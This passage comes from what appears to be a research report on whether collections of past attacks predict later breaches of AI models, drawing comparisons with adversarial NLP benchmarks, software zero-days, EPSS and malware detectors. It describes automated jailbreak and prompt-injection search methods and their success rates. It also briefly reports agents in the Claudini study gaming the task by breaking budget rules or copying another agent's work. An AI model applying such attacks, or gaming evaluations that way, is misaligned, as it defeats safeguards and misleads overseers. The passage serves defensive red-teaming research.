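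The 81.8% average includes one model that resisted most of the attacks, a version of Llama 3 that Gray Swan had hardened against jailbreaks. It was one of the ten models in the main comparison but not one of the 13. The attacks succeeded on it only 7.0% of the time, compared with an average of about 90% for the other nine models. Using that 90% to predict the hardened model's rate would have given a figure about 13 times the actual rate. Future systems may well be more like the hardened model than the other nine, since developers keep working on their defences. Zhang and colleagues did not try to find new attacks that would beat the hardened model, so the 7.0% doesn't show how safe it was.

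They also checked for bias towards the models that supplied the attacks. Leaving out Gemma 2 lowered the larger Gemma 3's score only from 97.4% to 96.8%, and leaving out both Llama models lowered the hardened Llama's from 7.0% to 5.6%. They found no evidence of significant bias, which is reassuring, but a bias would be hard to detect in Gemma 3 because nearly every attack on it succeeds. Successful attacks on the hardened Llama fell by a fifth, from 35 to 28, which could easily be chance.

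The rankings changed little when the researchers doubled the size of the set, left out one family of source models, or built a new set without any of the original attacks. τ between the old and new rankings was between 0.82 and 0.96, which means they disagreed on one to four of the 45 pairs, with the most disagreements for the entirely new set. The method therefore gives consistent results, but they could still be systematically wrong. The researchers didn't compare the ranking with breaches that other people found later, which they would have to do to show that it predicts anything.

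### SWAG and HellaSwag, 2018–2019

Researchers who test language understanding have been building tests from the failures of current models for longer than researchers who test with attacks. Their test items are ordinary questions, and a failure is a wrong answer. But they selected the items in much the same way as testers select attacks, so their experience shows what can happen when such tests are used on new models.

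*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. One question begins with a woman sitting down at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings mostly came from video captions, and a language model wrote 1,023 possible wrong endings for each caption.

A program then chose the wrong endings that were hardest to spot. In each round, it trained a group of four simple classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones, using features of style such as length and common words. It then replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily classified correctly with others that they misclassified. The rounds continued until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen almost to chance, and people then checked the questions. The best model at the time answered 59.2%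 correctly, compared with 88% for a group of five people voting on each answer.

Google's language model BERT came out a few months later and soon scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how. BERT scored 86.7% on the normal test and still scored 74.8% when it was shown only the endings, without the scene. When the words of each ending were also put in random order, it scored 60.4%, which was better than the best earlier model had scored on the normal test. BERT was largely recognising the style of machine-written text. The filter had removed the clues that its simple classifiers could detect but left others that a stronger model could use.

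The replacement, HellaSwag, had 70,000 questions. Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the filter and a better language model to write the wrong endings. BERT's score fell to 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%. A copy of BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on the new questions, where guessing would give 25%.

"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" also tries to estimate how the test would fare against future models. On a version of part of the test that used a smaller BERT as the filter, the full-sized BERT, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%. The stronger model had an advantage but did not solve the test. This is an easy way to approximate testing on a future model, and a tester could do the same with attacks by building a set from an older model's failures and running it on a newer one. But the step from a small BERT to a large one is modest compared with the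 arrival of BERT itself, which raised the best score on SWAG from 59% to 86%.

The 2019 HellaSwag paper estimated from the scores of existing models that reaching human level on the test would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both have improved a great deal since then, so nobody can check the estimate as stated. A forecast based on an attack set has the same weakness if it assumes that attackers and developers will keep working as they do now.

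### Adversarial NLI, 2019

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed workers a short passage and asked them to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and that a model would mislabel. Workers saw the model's answer after each attempt and could try up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds. At least two other people then checked that the worker's label was right. The test sets contain only statements that passed this check and that the model had got wrong.

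There were three rounds. Workers wrote against BERT in the first, and against versions of a stronger model, RoBERTa, in the others. Nie and colleagues then gave the test sets to both models, each trained only on two older collections of ordinary questions, SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Test | Model the workers tried to fool | BERT's score | RoBERTa's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | None | 91.3% | 92.6% |
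| MultiNLI | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary questions, but it did worse than BERT on questions people had written to fool RoBERTa. The gap in round 2 is small enough to be chance, but the gap in round 3 is not. BERT scored zero in round 1 because that set contains only its mistakes. Both models looked weak on sets made from their own failures or those of their close relatives. This doesn't always reverse a ranking. BERT was used to filter HellaSwag and still did better on it than any other model.

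The rounds also allow a rough back-test. The round 1 test set stayed the same while the researchers trained stronger models, and they recorded how often workers fooled each new one:

| Model | Errors on the round 1 set | Share of new statements that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, the target in round 1 | 100% | 18.3% |
| RoBERTa, the target in round 2 | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa, the target in round 3 | 28.8% | 6.9% |

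(The last column covers only passages from Wikipedia, because round 3 added other kinds of text.)

The matching order of the models in the two columns is only weak evidence that the old set predicts later failures, because BERT was bound to come last on a set of its own mistakes and the other two error rates on that set are too close to separate. The old set gave each RoBERTa model an error rate about four times as high as the workers' success rate. It therefore predicted too many breaches, whereas the set in the invented example predicted too few. Survivorship bias can inflate the error rate on later models even after those models have trained on similar examples, as both RoBERTa models had.

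The kinds of question changed as well. In round 1, 38% of sampled questions required reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates. The share fell to 32% in round 2 and much further in round 3, while questions that depended on the meanings of words became at least twice as common as in round 1. The new passages in round 3 may explain part of the shift, but Nie and colleagues think stronger models also led workers to use harder kinds of inference. Using a set from round 1 to predict later failures would have overstated the importance of reasoning about numbers.

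### A randomised trial of trying to fool a model

In all these projects, the items differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what effect trying to fool a model has. To isolate that effect, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model involved. Everyone saw the same passages and earned the same base pay of 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

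The study examined training data, not tests. The researchers trained models on either ordinary questions or the same amount of questions written to fool a model, then compared their scores. Training on the trick questions usually helped models answer trick questions written by other people. On one such set, RoBERTa's share of exactly right answers rose from 12.8% to 21.9%. But on 12 other varied question sets, ordinary questions were usually the better training data. For BERT, they were significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six.

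The reason may be that the bonus changed what people wrote about. BERT was probably good at questions about dates. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions from workers trying to fool BERT and 50 of the questions that fooled it. Workers wrote fewer of these questions when offered the bonus, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT cut the remaining share by about half. The questions that fooled BERT were also usually worse training data than a random sample of everything the same workers wrote.

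A collection of successful attacks is probably slanted in the same way towards the weaknesses of the models that people attacked. Kaushik and colleagues used the questions for training, so their trial can't show how much this slant harms a test. But the trial does support keeping some failed attempts, which come from the same people and cover a wider range.

### Which origin predicts best?

*JailbreaksOverTime*, *Jailbreak Distillation* and the older studies of language tests don't show whether sets built from observed attacks, theory or search best predict later breaches, which a tester choosing between them would most like to know. *Jailbreak Distillation* comes closest, since it compares the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which were observed attacks, with a pool that came mostly from automated methods. The pool's attacks succeeded three times as often, but they were also newer, and the researchers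 had selected them for success on four models. The study also measured how often attacks work, not how well they predict later breaches. For example, a set that breaches every model 80% of the time would be a poor guide to a model that real attackers breach 1% of the time.

To compare the three origins directly, a tester would freeze one set from each on the same date, with all three sets equal in size and given the same judge and number of attempts. The tester would then run the sets on the same later models and compare each set's ranking, rates and techniques with the same later breaches.

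Much of the material already exists. The Agent Red Teaming contest, which ended in April 2025, could supply the observed attacks. The tester could derive a second set from theories published by then, and produce a third with a search program that used only models from before that date. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held late that year, could supply the later breaches, since its models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which came out after the first contest. The comparison would somewhat favour observed attacks, because Gray Swan's contests probably attract some of the same people, who may reuse the same attacks. A fairer test would add breaches from attackers who entered neither contest.

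## What computer security shows about past attacks and later breaches

People who defend ordinary software also have to decide how much to prepare for attacks they have already seen. They have more history to learn from than people who test AI systems, because software makers, researchers and government agencies have kept dated records of flaws, fixes and break-ins for decades. These records show how often attackers reuse old ideas and how quickly a defence built on old examples goes out of date.

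### Variants of known flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Many zero-days closely resemble flaws that were already public. Maddie Stone, who tracked zero-days for Google, counted six variants of known flaws among the 24 detected in attacks in 2020 (*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone, 2021). Stone (2022) found at least nine among 18 in the first half of 2022, and Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, found 17 among 41 for the whole year. With numbers this small, the rise from 25% in 2020 to 41% in 2022 could be due to chance. More than a fifth of the 2022 zero-days were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years.

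Some variants barely differ from the original. Between late 2018 and early 2020, one attacker exploited four flaws of the same type in an old part of Internet Explorer, using the same method each time. Microsoft's fix for the second flaw did not stop the attack that had prompted it. Stone calls a patch "correct" if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and "comprehensive" if it also covers every variant. Software makers often block only the path a sample attack took, much as a filter can block the wording of a jailbreak but not its technique.

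Two of the nine variants from early 2022 appeared because a later change had undone an old fix, and running the old exploit against each new release should have caught both. One was in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Its developers fixed the flaw in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2016. At least four of the other variants needed a changed attack, such as a different route to the same error, so the old exploit would have failed and the software would have looked safe. A tester who understood the cause of the original flaw could have searched for the other routes.

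Attackers can quickly change an attack to get around a patch. *When Patches Fail* (2025), a post from the security company Netlas, gives the example of Microsoft's SharePoint. On 8 July 2025, Microsoft patched two flaws that researchers had demonstrated at a contest in May. By 18 July, attackers were using variants that reached the same weaknesses by other paths.

Stone's counts were made in hindsight, so they do not show that a defender could have predicted 41% of the zero-days. Google's researchers matched each variant to an older flaw after seeing it, just as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* chose its dictionary entries after seeing the attack. Tens of thousands of flaws become public every year and very few return as zero-days, so a defender would not have known which ones to follow up. The counts also include only detected attacks, and familiar-looking attacks may be easier to detect. Even with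 hindsight, 24 of the 41 zero-days in 2022 were not variants of any reported flaw.

Attackers may keep a technique but change their targets. In 2021, they were succeeding with "the same bug patterns and exploitation techniques" against the same kinds of target, according to Stone (quoted in The Hacker News, 2022). The targets have since shifted. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's latest review, counts 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, but not how many were variants. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, while business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the change to better browser security, but also think that attackers have become better at hiding. A test set built from the browser flaws of 2020 would now cover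 a small part of what attackers do, even if each flaw were still worth checking.

### Predicting which published flaws attackers will use

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit each published flaw within the next 30 days. It uses information such as whether working exploit code is available and how much people are discussing the flaw online. Companies use the scores to decide what to fix first. The usual alternative, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a flaw is from 0 to 10 but does not estimate whether anyone will exploit it.

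Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, tests its scores against later attacks. In one test, described in the company's *EPSS*, the developers took the scores from 1 February 2025 and recorded which flaws attackers exploited over the following 30 days. The company's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean fixing 50.7% of all flaws, and would cover 74.6% of those that attackers went on to exploit. With version 4 of EPSS, a company could cover about the same share by fixing only 6% of flaws. Version 3 became only slightly less accurate over two years.

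Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 published flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports scores of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gave version 3 a score of 0.779 on what appears to be a similar scale. The developers have since widened what they count as exploitation, for example by adding malware activity. The newer versions therefore have a different set of events to predict, so their lower scores don't show that the model has become worse.

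*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), an independent back-test, gives less impressive results. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% by each scoring system and checked which of those flaws joined the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. They left out flaws that were already on the list. The last column of the table shows how many newly listed flaws a random 5% would contain on average.

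| Flaws published | Number | Later joined the list | In top 5% by EPSS | In top 5% by CVSS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS clearly did better on the 2025 flaws. Many flaws share the same CVSS score, so Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, but no other tie-break would have raised the CVSS figure above 9. The 2026 figures are too small to show which system did better, and a different tie-break could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later joined the list were in neither system's top 5%.

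EPSS covered about three quarters of exploited flaws in its developer's test but only 40% and 27% in these. The two tests used different records of exploitation, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the developer's test includes flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and it is easier to predict that they will continue than which new flaw they will start exploiting. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed many of these easier cases. 92 of the 132 flaws from 2025 that joined the list within 210 days of publication were already on it before the 30-day forecast began.

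Waiting for more information can improve a forecast. A flaw published on 19 December 2025 had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week later and 0.638 after a month, and the government added it to its list in March. But attackers may exploit a flaw before that information is available. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited almost 29% of them on or before the day the flaw's entry appeared in the public catalogue, up from 23.6% the year before.

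*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) is more critical of EPSS. It examined monthly scores for 1,226 flaws on the government list and found that only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more before they were listed, while 22.4% had no score before then. The missing scores are a limitation, but 0.5 is a high threshold for such a rare event. The December flaw was already in the top 5% when its score was 0.035, so a company that fixed the highest-ranked flaws first would have dealt with it long before its score reached 0.5.

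EPSS forecasts do not cover undiscovered flaws. CERT/CC (2022), a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, points out that EPSS can only score a flaw that has an entry in the public catalogue. Similarly, better weights for the techniques in an attack set would not account for undiscovered techniques.

CERT/CC also criticised the source of the model's data. At the time, the model counted a flaw as exploited when an alarm went off on the network of a customer of one of two security companies, and only about a tenth of catalogued flaws had such an alarm. The scores therefore suited organisations with networks like those customers' and worked less well for hospitals or factories. The developers have since added other sources, but a record of attacks still depends on which networks are monitored and by whom.

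### Freezing a malware detector

Antivirus testers can directly measure how well knowledge of past attacks carries over to new ones. In a retrospective test, they stop a product from updating on a certain date and then test it on malware that appeared afterwards. The British testing organisation Virus Bulletin ran a version that compared detection of samples from the three weeks before the cut-off with detection of samples from the week after it. The drop in detection shows how much a product relies on prior data about the same or closely related malware. Customers are usually safer than the result suggests, because their products continue to update.

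Researchers have run longer tests of this kind on their own detectors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector trained on the first three months of Windows malware in a 14-month dataset and tested on each later month separately. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The detector caught 97–99% of the malware from known families and 70–96% of the rest. In the last two months, it caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%.

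A standard summary score for this detector stayed above 0.998 out of 1 over the same period. The first signs of ageing were the new families and a rise in false alarms. The researchers had set the false alarm rate at 0.1%, but it reached 0.62% in one month. An average over all attacks can therefore stay high while a growing share of them comes from families that nobody prepared for.

The features that a detector relies on also affect how quickly its performance declines. In *AsmRAG* (2026), an established detector's score fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months, while the score of a detector that looked for code with similar functions fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. *AsmRAG* attributes the difference to the fact that new malware often does the same things as old malware, even when it looks different.

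The performance of all these detectors declined slowly, as did that of the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested on 2023 data. Other detectors have declined much faster, and for years published results did not show the problem.

### TESSERACT, 2018

By 2018, researchers were reporting almost perfect scores for programs that detect malicious Android apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that much of this success came from how researchers arranged their tests. They re-tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

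They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of malware that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The usual method was to shuffle apps from all the years together, train the detector on nine tenths of them and test it on the remaining tenth. A detector tested this way has already seen relatives of most of the malware in the test, including some that appeared later. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with two other arrangements:

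| Arrangement | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on earlier apps, tested on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the bottom row matches real use, since a detector has to face malware that appears after its training. In the middle row, the test malware is older than the training data, just as replayed attacks are older than the new AI model they are tested on. Both detectors did much better on past malware than on future malware. Pendlebury and colleagues say that doing well on past malware matters, but that such experiments can be misleading because a detector will probably recognise anything related to what it has seen.

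A high proportion of malware in a test can hide the problem. When 90% of the apps in training and testing were malicious, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on later apps. But a program that labelled every app as malware would have scored about 0.95, since it would catch all the malware and be right 90% of the time. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18. A tester who checks a filter with a mix of attacks and harmless requests can make the same mistake by including too few harmless ones.

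### Newer tests of malware detectors

A later study found a similar decline over a longer period. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. Their best detector at the start had the following results:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
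| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector raised fewer false alarms as it got worse, so anyone who watched only the number of alarms might have thought the threat was shrinking. A falling success rate for a set of old attacks can mislead in the same way.

The size of the decline depends heavily on the data. Results in *LAMDA* varied widely from year to year. When Haque and colleagues repeated the test on another collection of Android apps, the share of missed malware rose from 22% to 48% and then stayed at about 45%. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two collections that covered the same years and followed the 2018 recommendations. All five detectors tested did better on one collection than on the other.

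The two collections differed in how their makers dated the apps, which app stores they used, and how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malware. One required 15 programs and the other four. Requiring 15 probably selects malware that is easier to detect, just as keeping only well-confirmed attacks can change what an attack set measures. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the malware collections they surveyed broke at least three of the paper's recommendations.

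Testers also have a reason to keep old malware samples. Security companies have reported that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared, and a test made only of the newest attacks would miss it.

Retraining detectors helps, but not always for long. According to *DRIFT* (2026), detectors of the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses get worse quickly, within one or two years, even when trained on recent data. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 study, also found that retrained detectors may perform inconsistently over time.

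### Inserted faults and real ones

Malware tests compare old attacks with new ones, but they don't compare observed attacks with artificial ones. Software engineers have made the equivalent comparison for software faults, because real faults are scarce and take a lot of work to collect. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of a piece of software and inserts one small fault into each, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Engineers then count how many of these faults their tests catch. The method assumes that the inserted faults resemble the mistakes programmers make, or at least that the same tests catch both.

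In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked whether deliberately inserted faults can stand in for real ones, using 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For each real fault, they took the tests that existed before it was found and added the test that exposed it. In 73% of cases, the added test also caught inserted faults that the others had missed. Sets of tests that caught more inserted faults also tended to catch more real ones, even when the researchers allowed for how much of the code the tests ran. But 17% of the real faults had no counterpart among the inserted ones, which were small slips. Some of these real faults, for instance, required a different algorithm to fix.

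Later work found a weaker link between catching inserted faults and catching real ones. Larger sets of tests tend to catch more faults of every kind, so the two can appear correlated just because some sets are larger than others. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found only weak correlations among sets of the same size. However, sets that caught a very high share of the inserted faults were noticeably better at catching real ones. Engineers can therefore reasonably aim to catch inserted faults, but the share caught is a poor way to judge which of two similar sets of tests is better.

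Artificial bugs have been a worse test of fuzzers, the programs that search for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs but none of the 50 known real ones in the same programs. The artificial bugs were mostly close to code that fuzzers reach easily. A score based on them would have greatly overstated how well the fuzzers find real bugs. The study also can't show whether artificial bugs rank fuzzers correctly, because all eight scored zero on the real ones.

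The nearest equivalent in AI testing is a set of attacks derived from theory or generated by a program. The software studies suggest comparing these attacks with real ones before treating a system's score on them as a forecast.

### HAWK, July 2026

A system that has withstood skilled and adaptive attackers can still fail against a better one. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let people verify that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, before anyone had put it into use.

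The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 would divide that work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's two years of review were in many ways a better test than a replay of old attacks, because the reviewers were experts who could invent new attacks and had full access to the design. HAWK did not change, so its failure came from a change in the attacker, not from a new feature or a badly made update. Two years without a break were good evidence of what that group could find in that time, but much weaker evidence of what a different attacker could find. Panfilov and colleagues' curve shows the same effect for language models.

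One broken scheme does not show how often this will happen. People heard about HAWK because the attack worked, and the case doesn't show how many schemes would resist the same model. Two years is also a short time in cryptography, where some methods have withstood decades of study. But the case does show that a record of failed attacks should include who the attackers were.

### How far the comparison with software holds

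A software patch changes particular lines of code. If the patch is correct, the old exploit fails every time until somebody changes the code again. Training a model makes some kinds of behaviour more or less likely across many inputs at once. It may reduce an attack's success rate from 40% to 1%, in which case an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. One failed replay is therefore weaker evidence that an attack has been fixed in a model than in a program.

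The difference can also help AI developers. Training a model on some attacks can protect it against others, whereas a patch for a printing component will not repair a flaw in a browser. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, for example, appears to have made its model more resistant to prompt injections written by humans. But because training can affect so much of a model's behaviour, its side effects are harder to predict. A change intended to make a model more helpful could weaken its resistance to an attack nobody was thinking about, so developers have more reason to repeat old tests after an update, even one that seems unrelated.

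A failed attack is usually a bigger setback for a software attacker than for someone trying to jailbreak a chat model, who can often reword the prompt and try again for a few cents. Stone describes the discovery of a zero-day in use as a failure for the attacker, who ideally has to find another flaw and build a new exploit from scratch. People attacking AI models may therefore abandon blocked techniques faster, or find small changes that revive them sooner, than the history of software attacks would suggest. The difference is smaller for an attack on a company's email agent, where repeated attempts might alert somebody.

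Old software attacks also stay useful because people are slow to update. In Stone's review of 2022, some Android users waited so long for fixes that attackers could use published flaws as if they were zero-days. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can move all its users to a new version at once, so attacks on the old version may not stay useful as long. Downloaded models are more like unpatched phones, because old copies can remain in use for years.

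The software record is also far more complete. EPSS works from a shared catalogue of flaws, and its developers collect evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 of them each month. Nothing on that scale exists for attacks on AI systems, where people may give one technique several names and seldom record how often it fails. Testers can copy the design of a security back-test, which uses a fixed date and the breaches that came after it, but they cannot assume its percentages apply to AI systems. Even if 41% of one year's zero-days were variants of known flaws, the share of next year's successful prompt injections that reuse a known technique could be much higher or much lower.

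## Combining sources, renewing the set and stating the result

A tester can combine observed attacks, theory and automated search, for example by starting a search from attacks that people have already used. Several teams have measured how much this helps.

### Searches that start from past attacks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a method that builds new attacks from tactics found in ordinary chat logs. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had not been asked to break the chatbots, and kept 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand, then had GPT-4 look for these and others. GPT-4 found 105,438 examples, which were merged into 5,688 clusters. To write a new attack, the method picks a few tactics at random and has a language model apply them to a plain harmful request.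 Filters then remove drafts that are off topic or no longer harmful.

On GPT-4, this method found a successful attack for 79.9% of requests, about the same as the 78.6% for PAIR, an earlier search in which one language model keeps revising an attack on another. The gap was wider when the researchers looked for several different attacks for the same request. The method's success rate, averaged over targets of one to five different attacks within 30 tries, was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR. Attacks counted as different if their texts were dissimilar enough, so some may share a technique. The tactics may also work best on weak models, since every prompt in the collection had to work on one to be included.

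The researchers also produced harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks, which a tester can use as a control for needless refusals.

Random combination wastes many tries. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics from this collection. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) adds a small program that learns which combinations to try. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program draws 500 combinations at random, estimates how well each will do, and picks one, with enough randomness to keep exploring. A language model writes the attack, a judge scores the target's reply, and the program updates its estimates. The program cannot pick a successful combination again, so it must apply what it has learnt to new ones.

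They compared random choice with a cautious version of the program, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on whatever has worked. The numbers in brackets show how many different harmful requests the successful attacks used:

| Target | Random choice | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
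| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 22% more requests because it kept choosing subjects that the model had handled badly. It suits a tester who wants to know how bad the weakest area is, while the cautious version gives a broader picture. The raw counts overstate the breadth of both. For example, the cautious version's successes on Llama-3-70B used 1,414 different tactics, but Zymet and colleagues could group these into nine families.

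What the program learnt on one model also helped on another. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B without further learning, almost three times the rate for random choice. A tester can therefore reuse what a search learnt instead of the texts it saved, which avoids some of the problems of a replay. But these are all open models from 2023 and 2024, and what was learnt on them may help less against a well-defended new one.

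Failed attacks can also guide the search for new ones, which is another reason to record them. *SIR* (2026) describes a method for attacking agents that operate a computer. The method analyses how the agent behaved in unsuccessful attempts and draws principles from this for later attacks.

### *Claudini*, March 2026

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote the search programs themselves. They had a library of 33 published methods, the results of each, and a script that tested new methods on a fixed computing budget. All the methods use a model's internals to find a short string that makes the model produce a chosen text. In each of about 100 rounds, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new method and tested it.

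One target was an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best published method got 19 of 40 new harmful requests past it, while the best methods from two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 got 30 and 32 past. Agents also developed methods on unrelated models, using random text as the goal. The best of these worked every time on the largest version of MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best published method worked 82% of the time after tuning.

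To see how much the library contributed, the researchers withheld it and gave the agents only GCG, an early gradient-based method. The scores below are losses, not success rates, and they fall towards zero as the target becomes certain to produce the chosen text.

| Starting material | Best loss, Opus 4.6 | Best loss, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 methods and their results | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG and internet access | 2.12 | 6.03 |

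Without the library, GPT-5.5 did worse than the strongest published method, which had a loss of 3.78 without changes. Opus 4.6 beat that loss, but not the 1.70 that the same method reached after routine automatic tuning. Neither agent started from scratch. Opus 4.6 found another published method online, and GPT-5.5 tried to build on the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same computers, until the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point in the run.

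Even with the library, most of the progress came from recombining and tuning old methods. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea, so adding a second agent may bring less variety than testers hope.

These results are a good reason to keep a well-organised record of past attacks. But the library contained search methods, and a collection of jailbreak texts might help less. The agents also needed watching, because in one run Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements and lowered its loss by breaking the rules, for example by using a longer string than the budget allowed. Breaking the rules did not help on requests outside its training data, so a tester should keep some requests out of the search and use them to score the final attacks.

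### A four-part test

A tester who wants to support more than one kind of claim needs more than one kind of attack:

| Part | What it can support | When to spend more on it |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Known vulnerabilities are still fixed | The developer updates the system often |
| Recent private attacks | One model is more robust than another | Somebody will choose a model by the result |
| Adaptive search with a stated budget | Finding a serious attack costs at least a certain amount by this method | Attackers can retry cheaply, or one breach would do great harm |
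| Skilled people | Experienced attackers did or did not find a serious attack in a given time | The system has new tools or abilities, or the search keeps finding the same techniques |

The set of old attacks can be large, because each one is cheap to run. The private attacks should be new to every model in the comparison and should not come from any of those models. Attacks first found on robust models are the most useful, as in the Arena. Theory helps with the last two parts, because the search and the people can both start from a list of what is new in the system.

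None of the four parts can show that no serious attack exists or that real attackers will succeed at a given rate. To learn the actual rate, a company has to monitor attacks after release.

Some developers already use several of these parts. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Gray Swan's tests, a public bug bounty, outside red-teamers, and the company's own manual and automated red teaming.

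A tester can divide a budget between search and people by estimating what each new technique costs. Suppose a search succeeds in 20% of attempts, at one cent per attempt, and one in 200 successes uses a technique not yet in the set. The search then finds one new technique per 1,000 attempts, for $10. Suppose people succeed in 3% of attempts, at ten cents per attempt, and 6% of their successes use a new technique. They find one every 556 attempts, for about $56. The search costs less per new technique until fewer than about one in 1,100 of its successes uses one. Even before then, some of the budget should go to people, because they may find techniques that the search could never produce.

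Choosing the right people matters too. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke anything.

Time may be scarcer than money. Some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A tester can prepare the old attacks, the private attacks and the search program before the model arrives, then spend most of those days on attacks by people and on running the search.

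### Three current programmes

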